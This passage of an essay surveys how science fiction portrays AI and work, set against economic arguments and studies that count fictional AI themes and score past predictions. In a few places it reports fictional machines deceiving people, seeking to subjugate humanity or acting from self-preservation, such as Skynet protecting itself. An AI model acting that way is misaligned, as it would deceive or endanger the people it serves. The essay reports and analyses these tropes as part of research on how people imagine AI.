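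To show why, Karnofsky borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people, each at a cost. Copies of a leading biologist could test all the ideas she has no time for, and copies of Google's chief executive could sit in on decisions at every level of the company. He argues that such a machine would matter more than warp drives or teleporters, because it would copy the minds that invent those things.

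The economic part of his argument relies on a feedback loop in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. He suggests that this loop made growth accelerate for most of history. It broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly steady for the last few hundred years. A duplicator would restore the loop because people could turn output into extra workers without spending twenty years raising them.

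He illustrates this with 100 people who each produce one unit a year. Making one duplicate takes ten units, and the group has five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5%. If the number of ideas grows in proportion to the population, output rises from 100 in the first year to 115.5 in the second, which is fast but not shocking. It reaches about 607 by the tenth year and about 15,800 by the sixteenth. If the population had stayed at 100, output in the sixteenth year would have been only 208.

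The result depends heavily on the supply of good ideas. If each one is harder to find than the last, extra people may only keep research from slowing down. Karnofsky acknowledges this, and that economists disagree about whether past growth followed the loop. Some physical limit would eventually stop the process, though he thinks the economy could double every year, or even every month, before reaching it.

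The economist Robin Hanson went into more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes a single new technology, the brain emulation or "em", which is a computer model of a person's brain that behaves as the person would. He then uses ordinary economics and other social science to work out the consequences. Employers copy the best workers, so most ems descend from a few hundred people. Competition pushes their wages down to roughly what it costs to keep them running. The economy doubles every month or so, and ordinary humans live on whatever investments they made in time.

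No film that kept its characters' jobs intact would hold up if its premise were worked out this consistently, and the book is useful mainly for showing what an author has to give up to be consistent. It isn't necessarily a good forecast, because nobody has emulated a human brain, and the AI systems that arrived first learned from text and don't have any particular person's habits or loyalties.

The fall in wages doesn't depend on emulation, however. Pascual Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, studies an economy in which computers can perform all economically valuable work. He finds that wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what a worker does. In his model, labor's share of national income goes to zero even though wages don't, because the rest of the economy grows so much larger. Restrepo also allows that some work not essential to growth may stay entirely human.

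### Rules made for people who come one at a time

These economists change the number of workers and keep much of the rest of economics as it is. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) argues that most of them make the same mistake as screenwriters: they usually assume that a few quantities will change after AGI while the structure of society stays the same. That assumption served economists well when enthusiasts made wild claims about the internet, but Kulveit expects it to fail for AGI.

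Kulveit's best example is comparative advantage, the standard reason for expecting people to keep their jobs even if machines do everything better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from her clients. But if the lawyer is a program, it can start a second copy to do the typing. If that copy costs a dollar an hour to run, nobody will pay the secretary more than that for the same work. Kulveit says the principle still holds, but the wage it predicts might be 10,000 times lower than the legal minimum.

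Other basic categories also stop applying. Economists divide the means of production into capital, which people own, and labor, which makes its own decisions and can't be owned. C-3PO fits neither category, because his masters buy him, sell him and wipe his memory like equipment, yet he learns, argues and takes offense like an employee. Property is often a database entry that a state is willing to enforce, so an economic model with fixed property rights relies on an assumption about who will hold power.

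Kulveit points out that if an analysis relies on ten such assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only about 0.6% of cases. This is the same kind of calculation as the one for Samantha's seven features, and it counts against Hanson's elaborate picture as much as against the cautious models.

An economist who commented under *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* agreed with most of it and blamed academic publishing. The economist said reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so researchers can publish much more easily by making small changes to old ones. On this account, economists understate disruption to satisfy reviewers, rather than to protect a plot as screenwriters do.

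Michael Dickens, who writes about charity and animal welfare, criticizes the same assumption among animal advocates in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026). These advocates expect AGI to solve the technical problems of growing meat from cells, but also expect today's farm lobby to keep getting the product banned. Dickens thinks the only plausible futures are that AI progress stops, because of a natural barrier or a deliberate choice, or that the world becomes radically strange. He would expect unemployment close to 100% even if AI never got beyond the level of a very clever person.

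To convey the pace of change, Dickens quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Kokotajlo imagines an ordinary person in England who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences those five centuries as five years. In the first year, the official religion changes three times in a season and the Spanish Armada comes and goes, but in December people still read by candlelight and travel by horse, as they did in January. The fourth year begins with railways. The telephone arrives in July, electric light in August and the airplane in November, and then the First World War kills several of the person's friends.

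The comparison assumes that everything outside the slow observer runs a hundred times faster, including harvests, mines and the growth of children. But AI that thought a hundred times faster than people would still have to wait a season for wheat. Dickens accepts part of this, saying five years might be too short because some kinds of progress can't proceed in parallel. He also says it might be too long, since the AIs Kokotajlo has in mind would be more intelligent than people as well as faster.

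One reader, Hazo, replied to Dickens that people themselves might not change much. Many shoppers already find cell-grown meat unpleasant and want food that seems natural, and they might keep wanting it whatever AI can do. The same could be true of teachers or therapists, if people prefer human ones for their own sake. Cunningham doubts that such preferences would prevent much other change. Over 200 years, people have largely switched from local tailors and musicians to catalogs and recordings. Even where a preference for humans lasted, it would protect only certain jobs, and output elsewhere would keep growing.

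### Why change could be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that software is easy to copy, but they reject the premise that a society with such machines would soon lose its jobs and institutions. Their reasons concern diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into regular use by firms and households.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides Narayanan made for the World Bank, divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers develop new methods, such as language models. Companies then build products from them, such as code editors with AI. Individuals try out the products, for instance by making simple apps, and finally people and organizations adapt. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. An insurer that wants to replace its claims department still needs a dependable product, trained staff and perhaps a change in the law.

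As evidence, the two cite their survey of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems still ran on decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety reasons. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop, while the program AlphaZero taught itself to play superhuman chess in hours, because a program can lose a million games without hurting anyone.

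In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered the complaint about their title by explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Powerful technologies usually have social effects that nobody foresaw, and they cite AI companions and chatbots that feed users' delusions as cases that surprised most observers. The widely predicted use of AI to swing elections had not happened when they wrote. They claim that benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, which leaves time to influence both. This claim does not depend on AI progress stalling, so they think neither a disappointing new model nor a brilliant one should change anyone's mind about it.

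They apply the same reasoning to machines that improve themselves. A program can rewrite its own code, but many of the limits on its power lie outside the code. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though everyone involved can see the harm in delaying its replacement. A large group of androids like Data might design a better system in a weekend, but approval could still take years.

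The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the two were studying the wrong adopters, because the pace of adoption depends on the most eager users, not the most cautious ones. A hospital may need years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can already ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan without consulting the hospital. The group thinks this is possible because language models are general and somewhat humanlike, so a lawyer can use one much as she would use a paralegal. If so, ordinary conversation, the feature that fiction got most nearly right, is also a reason to expect faster change than most fiction shows.

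The AI Futures Project's second reply was that AI companies can use their own newest models without approval from a body like a hospital board, so AI research could speed up before the rest of the economy had adapted. The resulting systems might then help build robots and overcome bureaucratic obstacles. The group expected this kind of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. It also questioned whether the long development of self-driving cars revealed any lasting limit, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

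The doctors' use of chatbots is good evidence that a tool can spread without anyone officially deciding to adopt it, but weaker evidence that institutions will give way, because a doctor who consults a chatbot still has a hospital job, a license and patients. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

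### A twenty-year delay, in numbers

Cunningham argues that even very slow diffusion of AI would not make an unchanged society plausible. He defines AGI more strictly than most people do, as AI that can perform every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot. In a standard model where labor has a two-thirds share of income, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59%. (His draft says a third, which seems to be a slip.) Once investment and research catch up, he expects potential output to double roughly every year.

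Suppose actual output lags behind potential output, closing only 3.5% of the gap each year. At that rate, closing half of a fixed gap would take about twenty years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level. Actual output has nearly tripled, and it goes on to grow by more than half each year, because 3.5% of such a large gap is still a lot.

The argument depends on the rule that society closes a constant fraction of the gap. Someone who holds the normal technology view can reject that rule, because courts, schools and firms may be able to absorb only a certain amount of change a year, however large the gap is. If the economy can add only 3.5% of its starting output each year, it will have grown by 17.5% after five years, and most people will still go to work. Neither rule has been tested on a technology whose potential doubles every year, because there has never been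 one.

Cunningham answers that rewards on this scale would give people overwhelming reasons to evade a regulation or move somewhere without it. He also treats any remaining bottleneck as proof that AGI hasn't arrived, since a machine that can do everything a person does can do any task that was waiting on a person. This follows from his definition of AGI, but it means his conclusion applies to Data, if someone could manufacture him, and much less clearly to a talking computer that has to ask a human to carry things.

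### The view from 1965

A writer may correctly predict what an AI assistant will be able to do and still have little idea how people will live with it. In 2021, Kokotajlo published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say its predictions about society were generally wrong in direction. They say he has conceded this.

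Dickens's strange future includes molecular machines and probes that copy themselves. A commenter called titotal objected that this wasn't especially strange, since it merely assumed that AI would soon deliver every technology already proposed. The commenter suggested that somebody from 1965 would be baffled by a future in which people carry immensely powerful computers in their pockets but have never traveled beyond the moon.

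People who raise this objection accept that society will change but reject claims to know how. The objection is a reason to doubt Dickens's list of inventions, but it doesn't support a story in which an android joins the crew and everything else stays the same. Dickens answered that it is reasonable to call AI too unpredictable to plan around. But he rejects forecasts in which AI transforms technology and regulations stay as they are, because assuming that governments won't change is also a prediction.

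## What the stories show, counted

Critics who say that fiction portrays society as unchanged usually cite *Star Wars*, and a defender can always answer with *Dune*. Examples alone won't settle which is more typical. That requires choosing a set of stories by a stated rule, sorting their contents into categories and counting the results, which several researchers have tried to do.

A count of this kind can show which pictures of AI are common, and so which ones people are likely to start from when they imagine the future, but not whether those pictures are right. For example, most of the AIs on screen are robots, but that isn't evidence that companies will ever sell robots.

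### Talking to the ship's computer

Benett Axtell chose *Star Trek: The Next Generation* for her count because a long series also shows people asking a computer for ordinary things like tea, while a single film would show only the exciting requests. She read 69,355 lines of transcripts and picked out the characters' exchanges with the ship's computers, including the ones that run the elevators, the food replicators and the holodeck, a room that simulates places and people. She found 1,372 exchanges, or about eight an episode.

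According to the University of Toronto's article on the paper, *Tea, Earl Grey, Hot* sorts what characters say to the computer into seven categories: commands, questions, statements, passwords, "wake-up" words that get the computer's attention, comments and conversation. About 95% of the exchanges were brief and functional, leaving around 70 others in seven years of television. A character who steps into the elevator says "Deck Five" without adding "please" or "thank you".

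Axtell and her co-author, Cosmin Munteanu, also compared the crew's habits with those of Alexa users. They published the comparison in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Axtell said the two groups "lined up amazingly well." Both spent much of their time on entertainment, such as music or the holodeck, and on small household jobs, such as making tea or adjusting the heating. The main difference was in analysis. The *Enterprise* computer can scan an unknown life form and identify it, and no voice assistant in 2021 could do anything comparable. Agents have since taken on a good deal of analysis, though someone has to supply the data.

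Axtell thought the companies might be making a mistake by pushing their assistants toward human conversation, because "maybe that's not what we really want." But the way the crew talks to the computer is weak evidence of what real people want, because screenwriters chose every word and had 45 minutes to tell a story. The count shows that the writers of a popular series mostly imagined speech as a way to operate a computer.

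It also leaves out the crew's many conversations with Data, because he isn't one of the ship's computers. Regular viewers saw two very different ways of talking to a machine, and a researcher who had coded Data's lines would have reported that people in the future often chat with their AI.

Anyone who disagrees with Axtell's categories can use the public dataset to reclassify the lines. Stevens writes in *Comparing Voice User Interfaces* that the dataset lists each line with its episode, speaker and type, along with the computer's response.

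### Thirty-five lessons

In 2018, Christopher Noessel published *Untold AI* on Sci-fi Interfaces, a project that grew out of a workshop at a retreat in Norway. He wanted to know what audiences would conclude about AI from a story, whatever its author intended. He suspected that science fiction subtly shapes how people talk, work and vote, and wanted to find out whether it repeatedly misled them.

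He listed films and television shows about AI, going back to 1927. The list had 120 titles by the time he looked at where they came from. For each title, he wrote a short lesson, or "takeaway", saying what it implied people should do about AI now. If he already had that takeaway, he tagged the title with it, and otherwise he added a new one. A title could have several takeaways, and he ended up with 35 different ones.

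The most common lesson was that AI will be a useful servant, so C-3PO and the *Enterprise* computer are typical in at least this respect. Next came the lessons that evil people will use AI for evil ends, that AI will try to subjugate humanity, that it will deceive people, and that AIs will be "special" citizens, a separate class with its own jobs or legal limits. The only other plainly hopeful lesson in the top ten was that AI will solve problems or do work that humans can't.

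Two results bear on the argument that fiction understates disruption. The lesson that AI can be copied came 27th of 35, and Noessel worded it as a warning that copying turns small problems into large ones. The lesson that AI will put people out of work isn't on the list. The closest lesson, that AI will "diminish" people as they come to depend on it and lose their skills, came 19th.

This is the best numerical support so far for the complaint that screen fiction ignores jobs, but it isn't strong. Noessel did the tagging himself and called it more a craft than a science. A film could also show mass unemployment in the background without making it the lesson.

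The ranking also depends on how much weight each title gets. Noessel weighted every title equally, so *The Next Generation*, which runs for more than 130 hours, counts the same as *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, which runs for under two and a half hours. He pointed out that audiences have probably spent much more time on Data's wish to be human than on Ultron's wish to destroy humanity. With titles weighted equally, the lesson that AI will want to become human ranked only 17th.

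### Lessons that worried no scientist

Noessel then collected recommendations from manifestos and books by AI researchers and institutes, and matched them against his 35 lessons. In a post on Sci-fi Interfaces, he describes eleven lessons that had no match and explains why he calls them pure fiction.

Two of them concern whether AIs will be ordinary or special citizens, which he thought could wait because AGI was still a long way off. He rejected six others mainly because an AI will be what its makers program it to be. In these stories, machines are born evil, suddenly develop feelings, long to be human, learn to love life by watching people, have comically human quirks, or go wrong because somebody copied them from a human mind. He read another two as stories about people. In one, humans can always tell a machine from a person, and in the other, humans gladly turn themselves into software.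 The last of the eleven is that AI can be copied.

Three of these lessons are among the ten most common: that AIs will be special citizens, that AI is evil, and that it spontaneously becomes sentient. The other seven matched something researchers were saying in 2018. That is a better record than the genre's reputation suggests, though the researchers could be wrong too.

Some of Noessel's reasons are also dated. "What we program it to be" describes a chess program better than a language model, and a comically human manner is less surprising in a machine that learned from human writing.

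His reason for setting aside copying was weak even in 2018. He wrote that if an AI is beneficial, its ability to copy itself is "not a problem," which is true only if the danger is an AI that nobody can shut down. Like the screenwriters, he overlooked that even harmless copies could put people out of work, as the 10,000 copies of the office program in the previous section could.

Researchers also worried about problems that films rarely cover. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written by Britain's national academy of sciences with a Cambridge research center, lists several that are hard to turn into a compelling story, including the robustness of digital infrastructure, bias and inaccuracy in automated decisions, and threats to privacy. Privacy is 22nd on Noessel's list. None of the list's lessons concerns a program that unfairly refuses somebody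 a loan. The closest, in 29th place, is that AI promises neutrality.

### Ease and obsolescence

Work does appear in a broader survey that included books and nonfiction. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) covers 300 works and sorts what people imagined into four pairs, each a hope and its matching fear.

The first hope is immortality, in which AI helps people live much longer. The matching fear is inhumanity, in which they lose their identity along the way, perhaps by moving their minds into machines. Another hope is gratification, in which AI fulfills people's desires, including the desire for company. The matching fear is alienation, in which people no longer need one another. *Her* contains both, since Samantha gives Theodore the company he might have sought from other people. Dominance is the hope that AI will give its owners power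 over others, and uprising is the fear that it will turn on its owners, as Skynet does.

The remaining pair is ease, a life free of work, and obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant. Cave and Dihal argue that control separates the hope from the fear in all four pairs. The Royal Society describes a computer analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

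In everyday work, control largely means ownership. A translator who owns a machine like C-3PO can take the afternoon off and send out the finished pages under her own name. If her employer owns the machine, she may lose her job. When a story doesn't mention who owns the machine or who receives the money it earns, readers can't tell whether its characters would gain free time or lose their jobs.

Many well-known stories about idle humans avoid this question by removing money. In *WALL-E* (2008), passengers on a spaceship have grown fat and helpless because machines do everything for them, and nobody seems to pay rent. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to protect people take over their work and then forbid anything risky, until people have nothing left to do. The main character, who sells a cheaper make of robot, loses his business to them, but his bigger problem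 is that he isn't allowed to do anything else. Stories like these treat obsolescence mainly as a loss of purpose, whereas people who are laid off usually have to deal with the loss of a paycheck first.

Novelists have sometimes worked out the economics as well. *Work in the Future* (Graham, 2026), an essay in SFRA Review, opens with a passage from Frederik Pohl's *Midas World* (1983). In it, forecasters, economists and politicians all expect workers to rise up violently against the robots that replace them, but, Pohl writes, "it didn't happen." In one of the book's stories, robots produce so much that the poor have to consume a quota of goods, while the rich are allowed to live simply and go to work. That future is unlikely, but Pohl did consider what happens to the rest of the economy when robots run the factories.

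Both ease and obsolescence also suggest that the machine takes over the whole job. Participants in the Royal Society's workshops warned that focusing only on robots replacing people directly distorts discussion of the future of work, which also needs to consider particular tasks and new kinds of business. A bookkeeper who keeps her job but now spends the day checking a program's entries fits neither category.

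Cave and Dihal's pairs show the range of what people have imagined, but not how often each idea occurs in films. With a colleague, they also asked the British public about the same eight hopes and fears. The pairs don't specify whose hopes these are. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, a reply in the journal AI & Society, interprets them in terms of gender. Its title alludes to Lester del Rey's story "Helen O'Loy" (1938), in which a man marries a household robot. He gets ease and gratification, while the women he might have married are the ones who could become obsolete.

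### Letting software do the reading

Two studies from 2025 used software for much of the work of analyzing films. For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) searched the Internet Movie Database for films about robots and artificial intelligence, found 113, and collected 565 pages of plot synopses.

The researchers gave the synopses to a program called Alceste, which cuts text into short passages and reduces related words to one form, so that "is" and "were" both become "be". It then groups passages that use similar vocabulary. The program placed 73% of the text in six groups, and the researchers named each group after reading its typical words.

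| Group | Share of classified text | Some typical words | Main films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.1% | fire, shoot, gun, run, truck | *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22.1% | ship, rebel, battle, falcon, escape | *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 16.8% | human, created, artificial, scientist | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 14.0% | tell, know, must, enigma | *Interstellar*, *The Imitation Game* |
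| Rule | 11.8% | ask, answer, matrix, phone | *The Matrix* series, *Eagle Eye* |
| Institution | 8.3% | president, soviet, government, military | *WarGames*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* |

The percentages are shares of the synopses' text, so a long, detailed synopsis adds more to the total than a short one. The 27% figure for AI as the enemy therefore doesn't mean that AI is the enemy in 27% of films.

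The names of the groups also depend on what the researchers already knew. The "support" vocabulary describes a war in space, and nothing in it indicates that machines help anyone. Peiro and colleagues added that idea from their knowledge of *Star Wars*. None of the typical words refer to translation, which is C-3PO's job.

The researchers list nearly 90 words typical of the six groups, and none concerns wages, housework or shopping. This fits the complaint about unchanged societies, but a synopsis follows the main characters and leaves out whatever is normal in their world. If a film about a stolen spaceship were set in a city where nobody had a job, the program would still put it in the group for ships and battles.

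*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a larger study, used a language model to list, from memory, works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and then to recall the moments of decision in each. The list came to 824 works, 95 of them scientific books. Asking for moral decisions favors stories in which something goes wrong, so uneventful uses of AI, such as a computer making tea, are unlikely to appear.

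The researchers also used a model to label why the machines decided badly, drawing on 13,058 moments from 783 of the works. The most common reason was misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), followed by cold utilitarian calculation (14.6%), conflicting goals (11.9%) and poor judgment of risk (11.3%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and lack of empathy for 0.5%.

On Noessel's list, by contrast, the lesson that AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways came 26th. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Noessel recorded what a whole film seemed to teach, while the model had to give a reason for each bad decision, and a misunderstood order is an easy reason to give. HAL's conflicting orders might be one cause among thousands in the model's count, while a viewer of the film may conclude only that the computer was sinister. Anyone who quotes a figure for how science fiction portrays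 AI should say what the researchers counted.

Sermanet and colleagues did not check the model's descriptions of the stories against all the original works, and some were wrong. For example, the model wrote that Skynet attacked humanity for the good of the planet, but in the film Skynet is protecting itself. The researchers thought most of the generated questions stayed close to the stories, and that exact accuracy didn't matter for their main purpose of writing test questions for robots.

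In the study, fictional machines acted in line with human values 21.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a Google language model given no special rules. The result is a poor guide to science fiction in general, because it comes from three people rating answers to 51 questions from six works. Those works included *The Terminator*, *2001* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which isn't fiction, and the sample left out C-3PO and Data.

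The two percentages also measure different things. The first is how often the raters approved of what a fictional machine did, and the second is how often the language model agreed with them about which options on a list were acceptable, where random guessing would score about 50%. The paper concludes that misunderstood orders are a plot device that doesn't match modern AI. But judging a list of options is much easier than acting well over a long task, and the model already knew the stories. The paper acknowledges this familiarity, and also that writers choose dramatic problems over the mundane ones that real robots may face.

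A more recent count, *The Nexus of Science Fiction, Box Office Success and Technology Representation* (2026), records 23 appearances of technology themes in the Marvel films, 15 of them AI and 8 robotics. AI is a frequent subject of the series, but finding out whether systems like Tony Stark's JARVIS replace any human workers would require a different kind of coding.

### Mostly American and mostly on screen

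American companies had at least a share in 103 of Noessel's 120 titles, or 86%. India makes nearly three times as many films as the United States but contributed only four, and Nigeria, another of the largest producers, contributed none. Noessel took this as a sign that those countries are less interested in AI. He warned that his list and the databases he used probably favor English, which could produce the same pattern. But he doubted better data would much change which countries lead.

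Where a film's production companies are based reveals little about a country's enthusiasm for AI. When he used this to rank countries, Australia came first because companies there had helped make two *Matrix* sequels, two *Resident Evil* films and a *Power Rangers* movie.

Peiro and colleagues cite figures showing that American productions hold 92.5% of the film market in the United States and 69% in Europe, so a mainly American sample is a reasonable record of what Western audiences have watched. It is a much worse record of what people everywhere have imagined. The Royal Society's report, which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts and isn't a systematic review, covers only the English-speaking West, apart from a comparison with Japan. Japanese fictional AIs also tend to have bodies but are more often friends or tools than servants. Astro Boy, the friendly robot hero of a comic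 that began in 1952, is the best-known example. Noessel's most common lesson, that AI will be a useful servant, might not be the most common in a Japanese sample.

The preference for film and television creates a further bias. Noessel found that about 74% of screen AIs were robots. The Royal Society suggests that writers imagine humanoid machines partly because humans are their model of intelligence, and partly because the machines do human jobs. But films and television also need characters that can be filmed and played by actors. The report's main examples of AI without a body are Forster's "The Machine Stops", Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and Banks's Culture novels, all of them prose. A count of novels might well find fewer robots. It would also include *Midas World* and *Rainbows End*, so the absence of unemployment from Noessel's 35 lessons is much weaker evidence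 about science fiction as a whole than about films and television.

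## How past predictions by science fiction writers scored

Measuring how often science fiction writers were right about the future takes a scored list of their predictions, failures included, rather than a count of what their stories contain. Arb Research, a research consultancy, made such a list in 2022 for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, known as the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reports that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

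Arb took the predictions entirely from the three science fiction writers' nonfiction. Its results therefore measure the writers' own judgment, and it did not score the plots of their stories.

### Three novelists outside their novels

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about the imaginary duplicator, explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* why he commissioned the study. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and had warned against looking only at people who are famous for getting something right. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought seriously about technology but were famous for something else. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked it up, and took the three names he found.

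This avoids the worst selection bias, but maybe not all of it. One reader objected that a novelist whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous would have been unlikely to stay among the Big Three. The three were also not typical novelists. The NASA document *Arthur C. Clarke* describes Clarke as also an engineer and scientist, and mentions an informal treaty under which he and Asimov agreed to call Asimov the better science writer. Clarke corresponded with the other two for decades, so their prediction records may be less independent than they look.

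Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Its researchers searched the files for passages that looked like predictions and checked them by hand. With help from contractors, they marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and noted whether it concerned what a technology could do, its effect on the economy, or its effect on culture. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones.

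Finally, the markers rated the predictions' difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the prediction was already common knowledge, a 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend, and a 5 that no trend pointed to it.

The writers' essays could differ considerably from their stories. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs and read passages from books. Karnofsky thinks this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. Clarke predicted, also in 1964, that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, and do business just as well from Tahiti as from London. Yet in his novel *Childhood's End* (1953), a twenty-first-century character has to visit a specialist library to identify a number in a star catalog.

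Asimov joked about his own record of predictions in fiction. According to Big Issue, his story "Everest" predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain, but it came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the top.

### The results

Karnofsky's tables cover 458 predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Arb marked 171 of them right, 218 wrong and 69 ambiguous or near misses. The percentages below leave out those 69. The column on economy and culture is derived by subtraction from Karnofsky's tables, which don't include it.

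| Writer | All predictions right | What technology could do | Effects on economy and culture | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

All three writers did worse on the economy and culture than on technology. Together they were right about technology in 51% of cases and about its effects in 35%. Karnofsky treated the effects as less relevant to his purpose, but they matter more to someone who wants to know what living with advanced AI will be like. Kokotajlo's essay about 2026 had the same weakness, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Part of the gap could come from the scoring, though, because it is harder to judge whether a culture has changed as predicted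 than whether a machine exists.

Asimov and Clarke scored higher on difficult predictions than on their predictions as a whole, which is odd because hard questions should produce more mistakes. The two may have been at their best when they departed from conventional wisdom. But the markers rated difficulty after they could know the outcome, and Arb called the top grade "prescient", which hardly fits a failed prediction. If markers hesitated to call a wrong guess prescient, they gave some difficult failures lower difficulty grades. Karnofsky, who commissioned the study, disputed Arb's decision to lower Clarke's prediction about satellites from a 4 to a 3. He thinks it was more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions that kept a 4.

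Under the strictest filter, which keeps only difficult technology predictions with a definite date, Asimov got five right and one wrong, Clarke got six right and five wrong, and Heinlein got none right and one wrong. These numbers are too small to rank the three writers.

Heinlein scored poorly in large part because he made outlandish claims about space travel. Many of his correct predictions were safe, such as that there would be no time travel. He was more thoughtful about minds, predicting that by 2000 people would know a great deal about how the brain works but still not know how matter becomes aware of itself. Karnofsky counts this among Heinlein's decent predictions.

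### How much depends on the marker

Around 1950, Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by a "multiple electronic 'brain'", would control all aircraft. Arb at first marked this right because aircraft have autopilots. A reader replied that Heinlein meant one central computer flying all the planes, which doesn't exist. Arb agreed to change the mark to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the prediction clearly wrong.

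In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat a small part of the study, using a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. The model found ten of them and gave seven of those ten the same mark as Arb did. Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its marks closer to Arb's, because it was generally harsher, so seven in ten probably overstates how often two independent markers would agree. In repeated runs on the same article, the model found anywhere from 12 to 17 predictions.

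Predictions in a novel are harder to score than those in an article written to predict the future, because a novel contains thousands of details and nobody can say which of them its author meant as predictions. SMARTmania's *Budoucnost z filmů je tady*, a Czech article on film inventions that now exist, gives several examples of this difficulty. In *Blade Runner* (1982), set in November 2019, the hero makes a $1.25 video call from a public booth. By the real November 2019, video calls were common, but people made them on their own phones and paid for data at most. In *Total Recall* (1990), a robot with a human face drives a taxi. Waymo's driverless taxis now make about half a million paid trips a week, with nobody in the driver's seat. A scorer would count the film as right if they took its prediction to be "taxis will drive themselves," but wrong if they took it to be "robots will drive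 taxis."

### Karnofsky's verdict and Luu's

Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine". He finds Asimov quite impressive and Clarke solid, though Clarke is harder to judge because many of his predictions concern the details of rocketry. He finds Heinlein unserious. He had liked Heinlein's remark that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but then found another text in which Heinlein expected them to conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay, so one of the two predictions about colds was certain to be right.

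He admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. Getting half right would be no achievement on questions where either answer was equally likely. But Asimov also predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that a manned expedition would be in the works. Such a claim could be wrong in several ways, so someone guessing would get far fewer than half of claims like it right.

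For comparison, Karnofsky cites an assessment that rated as accurate about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The novelists did about as well if the two sets of forecasts were equally hard, but nobody has established that they were. One critic interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident and called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks overconfidence is a separate failing, since people can be right about interesting questions 40–50% of the time and still look foolish because they sounded certain.

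Spicer notes that this kind of scoring is controversial and cites a critique by Dan Luu, a software engineer. Luu scored predictions himself, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found that very few were right. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for predicting that computers would soon surpass people, got 4 of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the half of a book that Luu read. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, did best with 10%. Several others had made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% by counting predictions that came true a year or two late and, in Luu's view, by being very generous with the rest.

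Luu attributes these failures to the futurists' habit of applying one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to every subject while knowing little about the subjects. Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year each year. By Luu's figures, the gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. Many earlier futurists, including the designer Jacque Fresco, also thought computers could solve nearly any problem.

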